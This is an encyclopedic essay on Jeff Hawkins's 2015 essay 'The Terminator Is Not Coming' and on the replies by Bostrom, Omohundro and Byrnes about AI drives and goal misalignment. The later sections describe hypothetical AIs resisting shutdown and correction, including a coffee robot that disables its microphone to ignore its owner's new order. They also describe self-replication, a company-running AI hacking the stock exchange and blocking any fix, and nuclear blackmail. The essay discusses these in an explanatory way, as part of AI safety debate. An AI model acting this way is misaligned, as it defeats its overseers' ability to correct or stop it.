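# Jeff Hawkins's 2015 essay "The Terminator Is Not Coming" and the replies to it

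## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and what Hawkins wrote against them

"The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us." is an essay by Jeff Hawkins, an American engineer, entrepreneur and brain researcher. The technology news site Re/code published it on 2 March 2015, and it is now on vox.com. Hawkins argued that intelligent machines will not develop a desire to dominate or harm people. He was answering the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had all warned in 2014 that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end very badly for humanity.

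The warnings were about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The supposed source of the danger was usually superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody had built one in 2015, so the dispute was over how such a system would behave, and Hawkins thought studying the brain could help settle it.

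### Hawkins and Numenta

Hawkins made his name in handheld computers. He founded Palm, the company behind the PalmPilot, in 1992 and left in 1998 to co-found Handspring. His interest in the brain predates both companies. He joined Intel in 1979 and, according to CIO Insight's *Jeff Hawkins reinvents artificial intelligence*, tried without success to persuade its chairman, Gordon Moore, to set up a research group on neurology and AI. In 1986 he entered a doctoral programme in biophysics at Berkeley, but the university rejected his proposal to develop a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in Menlo Park to develop one.

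Two years later he and the science writer Sandra Blakeslee published "On Intelligence", which presents the brain as a mechanism for predicting what will happen next. In 2005 Hawkins founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, and the researcher Dileep George, to build machine intelligence based on that theory.

The rest of the industry was moving towards deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on large amounts of data. The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014) billed Hawkins's project as one that might kill off neural networks. A month after the essay, MIT Technology Review's *IBM Tries an Unproven Brain-Inspired Approach to Machine Learning* (2015) reported that Numenta had "made little impact on the tech industry", although IBM had just set up a group to work on the company's algorithms. Hawkins was therefore writing from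 outside mainstream AI research and had a rival method to promote. His promises about machines modelled on the neocortex would not necessarily apply to machines built differently.

### What Musk, Hawking and Bostrom had said

Musk gave the most quoted warning. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Elon Musk Fears A.I.* (Leaf, 2017). *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (Marcus, 2014) dates the remarks to October 2014. Musk then described the man in the stories who has his pentagram and holy water and feels sure that he can control the demon. He also suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". Earlier that year, he had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence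 Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

In an early December interview with the BBC, partly about his new communication equipment, Hawking said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, also quotes his reason, which was that once people had built such a system, it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. Dowe points out that the idea was not new. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not coming soon, but that their dangers were serious enough to deserve a lot of thought beforehand.

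Musk and Hawking gave their warnings in single sentences, but the argument a critic has to answer is in Bostrom's book "Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies" (2014), which Brundage (2015) reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom first considers several ways to produce a superintelligence, including AI software, sped-up emulations of human brains and genetic enhancement of people, and judges AI the most plausible. He then argues that the default result would probably be catastrophic, and spends the rest of the book on ways to avoid it. He summarizes expert opinion as giving human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, with a real possibility that it comes much sooner or much later, and with outcomes ranging from extremely good to human extinction.

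In Bostrom's account, the danger comes from a very capable system pursuing a goal its makers specified badly, and the system need not hate anyone. He argues that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and that many goals make it useful for a system to keep running and gather resources. Brundage compares such a system to a genie that does what people asked for, not what they wish they had asked for. He borrows an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

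The film in Hawkins's title has a different premise. In "The Terminator", as Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* retells it, a military AI called Skynet deliberately starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android back in time to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. Newspapers and magazines repeatedly used that image. Dowe's own article on Hawking mentions Skynet, with a photograph. Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found the Terminator its most persistent obstacle in public discussion. Musk's demon metaphor added to the problem, because demons are malevolent by definition.

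So an essay can refute the Skynet scenario without answering Bostrom's argument. Brundage complained in 2015 that many opinion pieces tried to debunk Musk and the others by listing the limits of current AI, although Bostrom had argued that the safety problem is hard enough to justify research even if superintelligent machines are decades away. By then Musk had given $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

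### What Hawkins claimed

The outline below rests on later accounts of the essay and on Hawkins's other statements, not on the essay's text, so it cannot reproduce his order or all of his reasons. Two accounts matter most. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, gives the essay's date and cites it for one claim. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a reply to Hawkins. His index of such replies, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015), lists the reply's subjects as self-replication, anthropomorphic AI, intelligence explosion and timelines.

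Yampolskiy takes from the essay the claim that people can simply turn off any AI that misbehaves. He is an unsympathetic source, who likens scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial, and he gives the idea two sentences. He answers that a computer virus is already a very crude malevolent AI, and nobody can get rid of a virus by turning it off. Dowe had raised a similar doubt in 2014, suggesting that some systems might be too fast, and their components too small, for people to switch off easily.

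Yampolskiy's example involves self-replication, the first subject on Muehlhauser's list. Switching off any one computer doesn't stop a virus, because it has already copied itself to others. Hawkins made a similar point in December 2014 at iHuman, a Silicon Valley event. According to a summary of his talk in the trade paper EE Times, reposted by Jurvetson (2014) in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, he assured the audience that AI "isn't inherently dangerous", but that the ability to self-replicate is. Self-replication here means that a machine makes working copies of itself without human help. A machine that cannot do this runs on hardware that somebody can find and unplug, but on Hawkins's own view of where the danger lies, an off switch is not an adequate safeguard against a machine that can. It remains an open question whether an intelligent machine would acquire the ability, either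 from its makers or by working out how to copy itself.

Muehlhauser's second subject is anthropomorphic AI, the habit of imagining machines as people. Hawkins had opposed this habit for more than a decade. According to Montana State University's course notes *The Future of Intelligence*, he says in the last chapter of "On Intelligence" that people can build intelligent machines, but that these will not act human or deal with us in human ways. This view is based on his theory of the brain, which places hunger, fear and similar drives outside the neocortex, the only part he proposes to copy.

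An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines. It is what Hawking described to the BBC, and Bostrom gives it a simple form. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he calls recalcitrance:

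rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

While human researchers supply the effort, growth depends on their number and ability. Past a certain point the system does most of the work of improving itself, and effort then rises with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in the same proportion, the two cancel and growth is only linear. The outcome therefore depends on the difficulty, the bottom half of the fraction, and Brundage's review shows how little agreement there was about it. He quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that machines might run into a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that limits human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson doubted the explosion for another reason. He considered intelligence a name for many separate mental skills,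 so there is no one place where a single project could improve it and leave the rest of the world behind.

In notes on Hawkins's 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, an anonymous reader quotes his claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible because what people know about the world keeps changing and expanding. The claim is weak, because a changing world handicaps people too, and a superintelligence only has to be better than they are. The book came out six years after the essay, so Hawkins may not have made this argument in 2015.

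Hawkins was unusual among the sceptics because he expected success soon. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said at iHuman of reverse-engineering the cortex, which meant by the end of 2019. Understanding the cortex would not by itself produce a machine that matches a person, but Hawkins considered it the fastest route to one. In an earlier interview, InternetNews' *Jeff Hawkins, Innovator*, from when he still ran the Redwood institute, he expected his ideas to support a "huge industry" in ten years and said that what remained was mostly practical engineering. About ten years later, MIT Technology Review judged that they had had little impact, so his forecasts deserve some discount. His short timeline also meant that he could not reassure readers by saying such machines were far off, and he needed a reason why even one finished within a few years would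 be safe. Marcus, by contrast, granted that Musk and Hawking had a point but put the existential threat many decades off, and thought the nearer trouble was the amount of control that people were already handing to automated systems.

Hawkins predicts in the second sentence of his title that the future will be grateful, and his statements before and after 2015 indicate why. "On Intelligence" lists better speech recognition, better machine vision and smart cars as short-term gains, and attributes the larger changes to machines that think faster than brains, have more capacity, take in other kinds of sensory input and are easy to replicate. In June 2016 he and Dubinsky told the journalist Kara Swisher, on the Recode podcast episode *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta*, that people should not fear a takeover by machines and that AI would drive advances in technology for the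 rest of the century. Bostrom also counts speed, expandable memory and easy duplication among the advantages of digital minds, but he sees them as reasons to expect that such minds could escape human control.

### Other rebuttals of the time

Others disputed the warnings before Hawkins did. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, called the inevitable takeover by computers a mythology and treated Hawking's and Musk's alarm as a reaction to that mythology. A week before Hawkins's essay, Bertolucci (2015), in *No, AI Won't Kill Us All*, reported one expert's view that computers lack the imagination to wreak havoc.

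The closest parallels came from the website Edge, which asked its contributors for 2015 what they thought about machines that think. The psychologist Steven Pinker put his answer in his title, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel argued in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015) that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive and reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. His one exception was machines that had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive and could alter their own behaviour. These might become self-interested, though people would have to set that in motion.

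## Why Hawkins expects intelligent machines to have no drives of their own

Hawkins's reassurance depends on his theory that intelligence and motivation come from different parts of the brain. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which serves for prediction and planning.
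2. In people and other mammals, the neocortex learns this model.
3. Drives, such as hunger, fear and the urges to survive, reproduce and dominate, come from the rest of the brain, which Hawkins calls the old brain.
4. Engineers will copy the working principles of the neocortex and leave out the old brain's drives.
5. A world model, however good, does not generate drives.

Therefore an intelligent machine will have only the motivations that its designers put into it.

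The conclusion depends on the easily overlooked premise that a model generates no drives. If a model could generate drives, the copied cortex might still develop some even if engineers left out every human one.

Hawkins puts this most clearly in his 2021 book, which says that intelligent machines need a model of the world but "don't need to have human-like instincts for survival and procreation". He adds that we "have to go out of our way to design in motivations". The logician Gurevich, who quotes the statement about instincts in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), concludes that an AI without emotions is easier to build than one with them. Gurevich would leave emotions out because it might be hard to switch off a computer that begs you not to.

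### Prediction and the uniform cortex

Hawkins described the old and new parts of the brain in a July 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He calls the neocortex new because only mammals have one. It takes up 70 to 75 per cent of the human brain, and he credits it with sight, hearing, touch, language, mathematics and engineering. He counts the brainstem, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions) among the old parts. The old parts keep the heart and lungs going, control walking and running, and produce feelings such as anger and hunger.

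Hawkins's theory is that the neocortex learns patterns in the brain's changing input and predicts what will come next. Speech changes at the ear about every ten milliseconds, and the eyes jump three to five times a second, so the input keeps changing even when the scene does not. A hand moving over a coffee cup should meet the handle at a certain point, and if it doesn't, the brain corrects its model of the cup. Through many such corrections, the neocortex builds a model of the world that a person can use to move around, pick things up and make plans. Hawkins called the early version of the theory hierarchical temporal memory. "Temporal" refers to the changing patterns, "memory" to the stored model, and "hierarchical" to the way regions of the neocortex connect to one another in levels.

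He also holds that the whole neocortex learns in the same way. Spread flat, it is a sheet about the size of a dinner napkin and 2.5 millimetres thick, and its detailed circuitry looks much the same throughout, in both mice and people. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued from this similarity that the whole neocortex works on one principle. A patch of cortex handles vision because it is connected to the eyes, and would handle hearing if connected to the ears. Hawkins writes in MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* that the optic nerve, the auditory nerve and the spinal cord all deliver the same kind of signal, patterns of neural firing. A single learning algorithm could therefore serve every sense.

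Hawkins's case that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit rests on more than the tissue's appearance. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to cortex that normally processes sound, and that cortex developed visual responses. In people born blind, the area that would have handled sight takes on other work. The human neocortex also expanded within a few million years, which Hawkins thinks is too short for evolution to invent several complicated new abilities but long enough to make more copies of one circuit. People can also write software and make ice cream, though no specialized circuit can have evolved for either.

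The evidence from rewiring and blindness shows that cortex is flexible, but it is weaker evidence that a single algorithm explains the flexibility. Hawkins concedes that some regions have more of one cell type and that a few have a type that others lack. He told Fridman that some scientists refuse to believe in a common algorithm and that the evidence for it is overwhelming. In his introduction, Fridman mentioned the criticism that Hawkins's models lack a body of empirical support. The general idea has still won some support outside Numenta. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, has said that Hawkins helped convince him that a simple learning algorithm, scaled up, could reach general intelligence, though Hawkins thinks little of the deep networks that Ng went on to build.

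A uniform circuit that can learn to see, hear or do algebra starts out with no content of its own, so there is no reason to expect fear or ambition to be built into it. Uniformity also makes the plan practical, because engineers would have only one circuit to understand and could ignore the hundreds of specialized ones below it. But a general learner might still learn to want things.

### The thousand brains theory

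Hawkins dates his group's main breakthrough, which became the thousand brains theory, to around 2016. The theory divides the neocortex into roughly 150,000 cortical columns, small plugs of tissue that run through its thickness. Hawkins now proposes that many columns each learn a model of a whole object, such as a cup, whereas in the usual account of perception, low levels of the hierarchy detect edges and textures and only the top level recognizes the cup. A column builds its model by attaching what it senses to a location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object, so the model records where the cup's rim is relative to its handle.

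A single cortical column usually receives too little information to identify an object. A fingertip on a curved edge could be touching a cup, a bowl or a vase. So the columns that serve different fingers, and those that serve the eyes, exchange signals over long-range connections and converge on the object that fits all their inputs. Hawkins calls this voting. He applies the same explanation to abstract thought, which he described on Sam Harris's podcast in July 2021 as movement through a space of concepts.

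In Hawkins's thousand brains theory, cortical columns vote on what is there, and no step in the process ranks one state of the world above another. This fits his view that knowledge and motivation are separate, but he held that view long before he developed the theory. He had located intelligence in the neocortex by 2004 and published the essay before the breakthrough that led to the theory, so the theory could be wrong without much weakening his argument about drives.

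### The map and the tigers

Hawkins's 2021 book compares the neocortex to a map. People can use a map for good or bad purposes, but the map has no wish to go anywhere and won't develop one, however detailed it becomes. The comparison works well for what the neocortex knows but is less convincing for how it learns. A printed map is finished before anyone uses it, whereas a brain builds its map by moving the eyes and hands, so it needs some way to decide where to look next, which a map doesn't have.

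Hawkins's second illustration, an imagined conversation between the two parts of the brain, also includes the decision. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex consults its model and calmly reports two nearby places that had food in the past, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where tigers live. It has no preference for either route. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it immediately releases cortisol, a stress hormone, and other chemicals that in effect tell the neocortex to drop whatever it was thinking.

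In this story the old brain supplies both the desire for food that starts the search and the fear of tigers that ends it. The neocortex has neither drive, so on its own it would have done nothing. Hawkins accepts that a useful machine therefore needs some substitute for the old brain, since nobody, he writes, wants to send a team of robot builders to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. He expects engineers to design that substitute for the machine's job and to see no point in adding hunger, lust or a fear of death.

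Hawkins's 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, has a chapter called "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence". In it he addresses goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers intended, and treats motivation as something engineers must supply. On this account, the machine is safe if they supply it sensibly. That reassurance is more conditional than the off switch in his March 2015 essay or his advice not to fear a takeover in the June 2016 Recode interview. Around 2020 he also guessed that the work on the cortex would be done within 20 years, whereas in 2014 he had forecast five.

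### Zador and LeCun's evolutionary argument

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without dividing the brain in two. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their article in Scientific American, argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history as violent primates. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and wired those goals into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. Intelligence was a later adaptation that served the same goals, as horns and claws do. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun has said elsewhere, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that the drives to control resources and influence others "have been built into us by evolution for our survival" and that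 there is no reason to build them into machines.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. In both species, the males are the ones that fight, over mates. To Zador and LeCun, this suggests that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These examples show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to rule others. But none of these animals got its goals from an engineer, so we can't infer from them how a machine would behave if people were in the way of its goal.

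The two arguments would fail under different conditions. Hawkins relies on anatomy and a prediction about engineering, so his argument covers machines modelled on the neocortex and weakens if the neocortex turns out not to work without the old brain. Zador and LeCun rely on evolutionary history. Their argument covers any machine that natural selection didn't shape, including the deep learning systems that LeCun helped to invent, and it would hold even if the understanding of brain anatomy changed completely. It would fail for machines that copied themselves with variations, because those best at spreading would become more common. Hawkins had singled out self-replication in 2014 as the real danger, and the evolutionary argument explains better than his own theory does why it might be one.

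Hawkins also defines intelligence differently from Zador and LeCun. He defines it as learning a model, which can happen without a goal. Zador and LeCun define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal". By their definition, an intelligent system always has a goal, so their argument depends more openly on people choosing the right one.

### Whether a cortex can work alone

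Hawkins's division of the brain resembles an older theory, the triune brain, in which a mammalian layer sits on top of a reptilian core. Neuroscientists now widely reject that theory. Hawkins says a crocodile's brain is roughly equivalent to a human one without a proper neocortex, but crocodiles and birds both have a pallium, a region closely related to the neocortex. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek traces the pallium back to the earliest brains. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared birds with primates and found no obvious difference in intelligence between those with the same number of neurons. The cerebellum and the thalamus also expanded greatly, along with the neocortex, on the way from apes to humans.

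The age of the neocortex matters little to the safety argument. Hawkins could drop the word "new" and still say that learning and drives come from different parts of the brain. The more serious objection is that the parts he holds responsible for drives also do some of the thinking. Regions of the neocortex send signals to the basal ganglia, which send signals back through the thalamus. These loops help select movements, and many neuroscientists think they select thoughts in a similar way. If so, an engineer who copied only the neocortex would have left out part of the machinery of intelligence.

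In June 2015, three months after the essay, members of Numenta's mailing list questioned whether the cortex could work without the rest of the brain. One suspected that it could not function completely without the older structures on which it had evolved. Another doubted that the bulk of the brain was mere scaffolding, and pointed out that birds make tools without a neocortex. A defender of Hawkins replied that Hawkins said much the same, since an isolated cortex "knows virtually nothing and can cause nothing". Matt Taylor, who looked after the company's open-source community, added that its software already included stand-ins for structures outside the cortex, but that Numenta did not much care about making them biologically accurate.

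Hawkins made the same concession to Fridman in 2019, when he said that nobody could understand the neocortex in complete isolation but that one could get a long way "with just a few interfaces to the old parts of the brain". This is a fair answer as long as the interfaces carry no motivation, and a stand-in for the eye or the spinal cord carries none. But one contributor to the mailing list offered to build the missing pieces himself, and the first he listed was learning from a single signal of reward and punishment. A machine with that piece has a motivation, and its behaviour will depend on what the signal rewards.

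### Byrnes's repair

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who first became interested in brain-like AI through Hawkins, accepts most of these objections but still thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He draws the boundary around a larger learning subsystem instead of the neocortex alone. It includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia, and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. This subsystem learns from scratch, so it is useless to the animal at birth and becomes more useful with experience. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger and other bodily needs, are outside the subsystem and steer it by supplying reward. Simple versions of the learning subsystem go back to the earliest vertebrates, so Byrnes's version of the argument doesn't depend on mammals having a new layer.

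The repaired version of Hawkins's theory keeps the claim that matters most for drives, which is that the learning algorithm starts from scratch. Such an algorithm has no built-in basis for treating friends as good and lions as bad, and could as easily do the reverse. A source of reward outside the algorithm has to set these values. Engineers who copied the algorithm could therefore write a different source of reward, without hunger or lust, and Byrnes agrees with Hawkins completely on this point.

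Byrnes is less sure that intelligent machines could do without reward, as a pure map would have to. A system that learns only by prediction keeps only the ideas that come true. But the idea "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the brain acts on it, and so does the idea of keeping the arm still. Both predictions are accurate, so the system needs reward to choose between them. Byrnes thinks the same holds for ways of thinking, such as breaking a hard problem into parts or giving up on a dead end. He suspects that a learner without reward might answer questions whose answers come to mind quickly but do badly at those that take sustained work. If he is right, the pure map Hawkins describes is possible but limited, and people who want more capable machines will add reward.

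Reward also has to reach the right thoughts, which is harder than Hawkins's example of tigers suggests. An old brain might well recognize a predator, but it is much harder to see how it could recognize that its owner is unpopular. On Hawkins's theory, concern about popularity has to come from the old brain, but only the neocortex can work out whether someone is popular. Byrnes called this a gaping hole in our understanding of the brain and found no answer to it in Hawkins's book.

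Byrnes answers partly that the learning subsystem stores wants along with facts. When somebody thinks "I really want to get out of debt", Byrnes says, the meaning of "debt" is stored in the connections of the neocortex and the wanting in those of the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia. The two are anatomically separate, as Hawkins would expect, but experience has shaped both. People wish to be solvent because their brains have linked money to things they already cared about, not because a gene specifies that wish. A machine built on this plan would acquire wants in the same way, and its designers would have written only the reward signal from which those wants grew. That is one reason Byrnes, who shares much of Hawkins's theory, still considers such a machine dangerous.

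## The reply that almost any goal can lead a machine to dangerous ones

Hawkins accepts that a useful machine needs a goal, and he expects its makers to choose a sensible one. Risk proponents, who argue that advanced AI poses an existential risk that deserves work now, think even a sensible goal can cause trouble. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee can't do it while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it an urge to survive.

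### Who was answering Hawkins

When Re/code published the essay, Muehlhauser led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Three months later, he told supporters in *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) that he was leaving for a research job at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The index entry for his reply to Hawkins lists the reply's four subjects but not the statement he was answering. It could be the Re/code essay or something else Hawkins said after September 2014, when the index begins.

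In his index, Muehlhauser files his replies to Ng and LeCun under "malevolence confusion", and his reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni under "convergent instrumental goals", which is the argument in the coffee example. The entry for Hawkins has neither label, so his reply to Hawkins was probably not mainly about convergent instrumental goals.

Byrnes used this argument against Hawkins in detail in a 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*. The writer and podcast host Sam Harris also challenged Hawkins directly that year. The argument itself comes from two general papers that predate Hawkins's essay, one published by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the other by Bostrom in 2012.

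### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper, "The Superintelligent Will", sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making paperclips as its final goal.

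Hawkins could accept nearly all of this. He and Bostrom both hold that intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, and both warn against picturing AI as a kind of person. Bostrom writes in the same paper that an AI's motives could be less human than a space alien's.

Yet they draw opposite conclusions. Hawkins infers that a machine won't have harmful goals unless somebody designs them in. Bostrom infers that nobody can take good goals for granted, because a machine won't become benevolent simply by becoming clever. The thesis alone supports neither forecast, because it is a claim about what is possible rather than what engineers are likely to build.

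Other sceptics have also found the thesis easy to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Muehlhauser's institute, asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps in the argument for worrying about AI he rejected. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". His only complaint was that Yudkowsky's other wordings of the thesis had too much jargon for him to judge them.

Bostrom's thesis is about agents that pursue something, so Hawkins's safest machine, a neocortex with no motivation at all, is not a counterexample. One reader of Byrnes's review asked whether such a machine would be the perfect tool. Byrnes, who had once been keen on the idea, answered that people want robots that do things, and that everyone would agree to do without them only if there were a rock-solid proof of catastrophe. Hawkins also wants robots that do things, including some he would send to build on Mars,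 so the disagreement is about what happens after engineers add a goal.

### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. Omohundro usually gets the credit for it. His 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", opens with a seemingly harmless example, a robot that plays chess. Omohundro argues that without special precautions the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this would help it to win at chess.

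Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but Hawkins uses the word for something that evolution or an engineer built in. Hawkins thinks engineers would have to go out of their way to add a survival instinct. In Omohundro's view, drives, including one that works like a survival instinct, appear in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking machine unless its makers counteract them.

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five instrumental goals that a wide range of final goals would favour:

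- staying in operation, because a machine that has stopped can usually do little for its goal
- keeping its present final goal, because a machine with a new goal would stop working towards the old one
- improving its own reasoning and knowledge, because better decisions make success more likely
- developing better technology, because it gets more out of the same materials
- acquiring resources, because most projects go better with more energy, material and computing power.

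Self-replication, the danger Hawkins takes most seriously, is not on the list, but it would serve several of the listed goals. A second copy of a program can keep running after somebody turns off the first, and a thousand copies can do more work than one. If the argument is right, a machine could have a reason to copy itself even if nobody had given it that goal.

A machine need not dislike people to be a danger to them. Caplan quotes Yudkowsky's example of a machine that maximizes paperclips, which doesn't hate you, but could turn your atoms into paperclips. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* also says the danger comes from running an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified it, with effects that they may be unable to predict or reverse. People still make this argument. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of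 AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, that AI could work out intermediate goals that make it "want to get rid of people", even if nobody had set out to misuse it.

Instrumental convergence rests on several assumptions. The machine has to choose actions by predicting how well their results will meet a goal. Its world model has to include the machine itself, so that it can predict someone turning it off or changing its orders. The goal has to leave out, or undervalue, the wishes of the people who might do that. Resisting them also has to be more likely to achieve the goal than cooperating, which depends on the machine's abilities and access.

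An ordinary chess program doesn't meet these conditions, because it compares board positions and has no representation of its own plug. Hawkins's machines would come closer, because a more complete world model is more likely to include the machine's own off switch.

### The coffee robot

Byrnes applies the argument to Hawkins's own design. In the story of the tigers, the neocortex proposes ideas and the old brain accepts or vetoes them. Byrnes uses the name "the Judge" for the part that vetoes. He borrows the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading proponent of the view that AI is a risk. Byrnes assumes, for the sake of argument, that the robot's makers managed to give it only this goal. The robot's artificial neocortex comes up with plans, and the Judge scores each one by whether the coffee would arrive.

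Before the robot has fetched the coffee, its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot sees the owner coming and predicts that once it hears the new order, its only goal will become fetching tea, and the coffee will never arrive. Nobody has changed the Judge yet, so it still scores outcomes by whether the coffee arrives, and it rejects this one. The planner then finds that if the robot shuts off its microphone, it won't hear the order and the coffee will arrive. The Judge approves this plan, so the robot shuts off its microphone.

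In Byrnes's version the robot knows that a new order is coming, but the mere possibility of one can be enough to make it ignore its owner. Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten when nobody interrupts, and there is a one-in-five chance that its owner will want something else. If it listens, the chance that the coffee arrives is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it doesn't listen, the chance is 90 per cent. The robot therefore does better by not listening, unless that lowers its chance of success by more than 18 percentage points, for example because the owner notices and pulls the plug. An off switch can keep this robot obedient, but only while the robot expects the owner to be able to use it.

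Byrnes agrees that engineers should aim for a better goal, such as fetching the coffee unless the owner says otherwise, but even this small change is awkward to score. If the Judge gives no credit for a cancelled order, the robot again has a reason to shut off its microphone. If it gives full credit, the robot might do best by annoying its owner into cancelling, which is easier than making coffee. Byrnes worries more that nobody knows how to install a complicated motivation precisely. If the process is gradual and error-prone, and most of the goals it might produce favour self-preservation, then careful and well-meaning engineers could still build a machine that resists correction.

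### Two ways for the Judge to fail

Byrnes expects the Judge to be a fairly simple algorithm that people write. If the Judge were itself an intelligent machine that understood the world, it would need a motivation of its own, and its makers would have the same problem again. But a simple Judge can't understand most of the plans it has to score. For example, a robot on Mars might run out of the lubricant it needs for a gear in an oxygen-making machine, and the Judge would have no concept of lubricant.

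Byrnes's solution is for the Judge to learn values by working backwards from the goal, starting with the finished colony as good. When the planner models an oxygen machine that helps create the colony, the Judge marks the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as probably good too. It can then pass some of that value to the gear, and from the gear to the lubricant. Byrnes believes the human brain does something similar. This arrangement can produce goal misalignment in two ways.

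Outer misalignment means the Judge scores the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company. Its Judge scores it only on raising the share price, because the shareholders' lawyers insist on that measure. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions. Meanwhile it learns how to hack the stock exchange, set the price to infinity, and stop anyone from restoring the system. The share price was a reasonable proxy for good management only while the machine had no better way to raise it than running the company well.

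Inner misalignment means that the values recorded along the way drift from how the Judge would rate the actual results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins. His old brain supplied his motivations, yet his book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he favours doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins, with this plan, sees little that could go wrong when engineers give a machine a similar motivation system.

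One reader disputed the premise that the Judge must be simple. The reader suggested that it could be a large neural network trained to recognize patterns, which wouldn't need motivations of its own. Byrnes conceded that this might work, but said it might take thousands of examples of a machine accepting correction and thousands of a machine refusing it, and he didn't know where they would come from. Training the Judge would avoid the difficulty of writing it by hand, but it could still learn to approve of the wrong things.

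### Hawkins's case against goal misalignment

Hawkins's 2021 book describes goal misalignment accurately and compares it to the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. He considers it improbable because the machine would have to accept one request, ignore all later ones, and seize enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it.

Hawkins argues that no sensible engineer would design a machine to ignore later requests. The coffee robot example answers this argument. The robot's makers designed it to fetch coffee, and it ignored the order for tea because listening would have interfered with that goal. Hawkins's argument holds only if engineers can reliably give a machine the goal of accepting new orders, which Byrnes regards as an unsolved problem.

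Hawkins's argument about resources is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the machine's goals. A coffee robot that stops responding to orders is still a small machine that somebody can unplug. To be unstoppable, he writes, a machine would have to control the vast majority of the world's communications, production and transport. He also considers blackmail, such as a machine in charge of nuclear weapons threatening to use them if anyone interferes. His remedy is to avoid giving such power to a single person or machine, just as governments require several people to launch a missile.

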